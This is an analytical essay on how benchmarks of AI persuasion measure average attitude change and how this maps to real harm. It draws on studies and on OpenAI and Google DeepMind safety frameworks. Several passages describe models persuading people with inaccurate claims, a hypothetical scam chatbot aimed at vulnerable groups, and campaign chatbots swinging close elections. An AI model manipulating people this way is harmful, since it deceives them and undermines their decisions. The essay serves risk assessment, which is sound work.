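Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. Three of the four experiments measured attitudes to ten policies, and in the first two the AI moved people by 13.9 points on average. Its lead over human persuaders ranged from 8.2 points over randomly chosen laypeople to 4.1 over elite debaters who had practised against it. To give the humans their best chance, the team let the debaters pick the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, so the average effect comes from topics on which people may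 be easier to move than usual.

A third kind of benchmark averages over studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between language models and humans from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because this result compares models with humans, it doesn't mean that the models had no effect. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the analysis includes no models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

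About 76% of the variation between the 12 results reflects real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true difference in a new study of this kind could easily be 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, so an average of zero is not much of a guide to any particular case. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the conversation format and the topic explained the variation. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but the analysis estimates six numbers from 12 results, so it may largely fit noise. They did not record participants' prior attitudes.

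### Why an average can rank models well

An average uses everyone in the sample, so it is much more precise than a comparison of subgroups, which can take 4 or 16 times as many people. Random assignment also gives every model the same kind of audience, so if people on Prolific are unusually easy to persuade, all the scores will be too high, but the ranking of the models may still be right.

The order survives a change of audience under a fairly weak condition. The groups don't have to respond equally. One model only has to beat the other in every group, because it then stays ahead in any mix of those groups. In the table above, Claude beats Gemini and Gemini beats Grok in all four groups, so no audience made up of these groups would reverse that order. (The gaps are small in places, and some of them may be chance.)

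GPT-5's rank is less stable. It did better than Claude among tuition supporters and worse than Gemini among tuition opponents. If every participant hears the case against their own view on tuition, GPT-5 overtakes Claude once supporters make up more than 82% of the audience, or 67% on the original five-point scale. Such audiences are plausible, because someone worried about a campaign against the tuition policy should look mainly at its supporters. In that group GPT-5 moved 9.1% and Claude 7.1%, a difference well within the margin of error.

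The instructions given to the models affected the ranking more than the audience did. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used an instruction to rely on information. GPT-5 ranked first with the plain instruction (20.4 points) and last with the information instruction (11.0), while Claude scored 17.4 and 20.3 respectively. A campaign could try both instructions and keep the better one for each model, and the two models would then score about the same. An assessor who wants a better ranking should probably test more prompts before testing more subgroups.

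When Hackenburg and colleagues split their participants by 14 traits into 49 groups, the AI's lead over humans was statistically significant in 45 of them. Only two traits significantly changed the size of the lead. It fell from 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement with the position to 3.7 among people at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agreed more had less room to move. It was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

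### Two models that both score 4

An average-effect benchmark can give two models the same score even when they would have very different consequences. Suppose model A moves everyone by 4 points on a 100-point scale, while model B moves a random fifth of people by 20 points and moves no one else. Both models score 4, but their practical consequences depend on how many people cross some decision threshold, such as the midpoint at which they start to support a policy.

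| Where people start | Cross 50 with model A | Cross 50 with model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 4% | 4% |
| 30% at 47, everyone else above 50 or below 30 | 30% | 6% |
| 30% at 35, everyone else above 50 or below 30 | 0% | 6% |

If opinions are spread evenly, both models move 4% of people across the threshold. Model A moves everyone who starts within 4 points of it, and model B moves a fifth of the 20% who start within 20 points. If people are instead clustered less than 4 points short of the threshold, model A moves five times as many across as model B. If they are clustered between 4 and 20 points short, model A moves none of them across, and model B is the greater concern.

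So an assessor needs to know where people start as well as how far they move. For example, in the comparison with expert humans, 48% of people who initially opposed the assigned position ended up supporting it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the various groups of humans. The AI led by a few points on the scale and by 16.5 percentage points in conversions. Some of these people would have changed sides after any conversation, but that affects the AI and human groups alike.

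An assessor also needs to convert scores from studies that admit only believers before comparing them with scores for the whole public. If believers are 30% of the public and nobody else moves, a 12-point effect among believers is 3.6 points overall, slightly less than the effect of a chatbot that moves everyone by 4 points.

### Risk as a sum over groups

To get from effects to harm, an assessor can divide the public into groups and add up

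population share × exposure × effect × harm per person moved

for each of them. Exposure is the share of a group that has the conversation. Effect here means the share of those people who make a different decision because of it. Multiplying the sum by the size of the population gives the total harm.

A benchmark supplies only an average of the third term. Whether that is enough depends on how the effect varies along with the terms on either side of it. Write w for a group's exposure multiplied by its harm per person moved. Then, averaging over the population,

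average of (w × effect) = average w × average effect + covariance of w and effect

The covariance is positive if the groups with a high w respond most, negative if they respond least, and zero if w and the effect are unrelated. Splitting people by prior attitude changes the risk estimate only through this covariance. The effect can therefore differ greatly between opponents and supporters without changing the total.

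The table gives four cases for a population of one million. In each, 2% of people have the conversation and the average effect is 5 percentage points, so an assessor who knew only the averages would expect 1,000 people to change their decision. Each cell shows exposure, then effect in percentage points.

| Case | Opponents (40%) | Undecided (20%) | Supporters (40%) | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
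| Equal effects, unequal exposure | 0.5%, 5 | 2%, 5 | 3.5%, 5 | 1,000 |
| Only opponents respond, equal exposure | 2%, 12.5 | 2%, 0 | 2%, 0 | 1,000 |
| Only opponents respond, and they rarely chat | 0.5%, 12.5 | 2%, 0 | 3.5%, 0 | 250 |
| The undecided respond most, and a campaign targets them | 0.5%, 2 | 8%, 17 | 0.5%, 2 | 2,800 |

In the first two cases, the average effect estimates the risk accurately. The second case could describe a company that slips political arguments into a chatbot people already use, as in the eight-week experiment, since users of every opinion would be about equally likely to see the arguments. The third probably fits a campaign's own chatbot better. Opponents tend to change their views most in experiments but seem less likely to choose a chatbot from the other side, so the average effect would overstate the risk.

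The fourth case matters most in a close election. If the campaign's candidate is 4,000 votes behind, 1,000 people switching from the rival would narrow the gap by 2,000 votes, but the candidate would still lose. With 2,800 switchers, the candidate would win. Harm per person moved isn't constant, because almost all of the harm comes from the votes that change who wins. It also differs between groups, since a switcher changes the margin by two votes and a supporter who decides to turn out changes it by one.

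Small vulnerable groups can raise the estimate much further. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a scam that often targeted American men in their 40s in medical professions by replying to their social media posts about golf. Imagine a scam chatbot that fools 10% of an especially vulnerable 2% of the population and 0.2% of everyone else, or about 0.4% of people overall. Scammers would fool about 80 of 20,000 people contacted at random, but 2,000 of 20,000 vulnerable people. A benchmark with 1,000 participants would include about 20 vulnerable people, half of them in the control group, so it could hardly detect that the scam works better on them.

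Models with the same score can also differ in how much harm they do per person persuaded. In the comparison with expert humans, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A model that persuades people with falsehoods can therefore score as well as one that uses facts, although most assessors would consider the first more harmful.

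### From opinions to actions

Nearly all benchmarks measure people's opinions, not the actions that cause most of the harms assessors worry about. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both, with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to persuade people to sign one of several real petitions, on topics such as facial recognition and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

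The persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points over a neutral conversation in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. These are large effects on a real political act, though one that takes fairly little effort. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

The team then found that the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not also produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. On their own, these correlations are weak evidence because they rest on so few data points. Their 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

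The results for one strategy, telling a chatbot to give people facts about the issue, are more convincing. It worked well for attitudes in both experiments. In the first, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signatures by about the same amount as they did (12 points against 13). In the second, it was the worst of the eight strategies for signatures, at 16.2 points, while a strategy that let the chatbot combine all the others was the best, at 23.7. An assessor who used effects on attitudes to identify the most dangerous strategy could easily have picked the wrong one.

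Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues checked that ceiling effects could not explain this. The pattern makes sense, since supporters have little left to be persuaded of but may not have signed anything yet. An assessor who splits a benchmark by prior attitude but measures only opinions would therefore see supporters barely move, and might conclude that they are safe to ignore when they are the group most likely to act.

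Attitude benchmarks can still help predict behaviour, even though their ranking of the eight strategies did not carry over to signing. All eight raised signing by 16 to 24 points, so a chatbot's choice of strategy mattered less than whether people talked to it at all. In the fourth experiment of the comparison with expert humans, AI also beat professional canvassers at raising money for charity, as it had at changing attitudes. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7.

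### Why a correct ranking can give a bad forecast

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The AI still ranked ahead of the humans, but a forecast that applied the original 12.9 points to an election ten months away would have been almost seven times too high.

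Ranking models requires only that errors affect them all similarly, but forecasting harm requires the actual size of every term in the sum, and each one can be wrong by a large factor. Exposure is the most uncertain term. About 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' 2025 advertisement on Meta wrote to the chatbot, while hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Choosing between these starting points changes a forecast far more than splitting by prior attitude does. In the table of four cases, splitting gives results from a quarter of the average-based estimate to nearly three times that estimate.

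It therefore makes sense for an assessor with a limited budget to find out first how many people a persuasive model would reach, and then whether those people are the ones who respond. Benchmarks could help with the second question with little extra work. Most already ask for people's opinions beforehand, so they could report the effect separately for opponents, undecided people and supporters, and the size of each group. Assessors could then apply their own weights, as anyone can with the four groups in Chen and colleagues' results.

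### What the safety frameworks ask for

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, each with a scale from low to critical. The company dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described this as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi quotes these reasons in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds them unconvincing.

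Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Because the framework has no persuasion category, no persuasion benchmark score can trigger that rule. The framework may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it because of hacking rather than persuasion.

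OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has since brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI published this second document in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, among them the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It defines three tiers of risk each for hacking, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over AI. It defines none for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach there exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The section on manipulation does not require measuring an average effect or effects by subgroup.

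Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for models with powerful manipulative capabilities. An average-effect benchmark could help establish whether a model has reached that level. It would not show whether the people the model influences are likely to encounter it in practice, or whether they would do something harmful as a result.

OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because a company that watches how people use its models can learn about exposure, which survey experiments cannot measure. But monitoring starts only after a model's release and has no control group. OpenAI could find out that scammers were using ChatGPT to write to men in medical professions, but not how many of those men would have fallen for messages the scammers wrote themselves.
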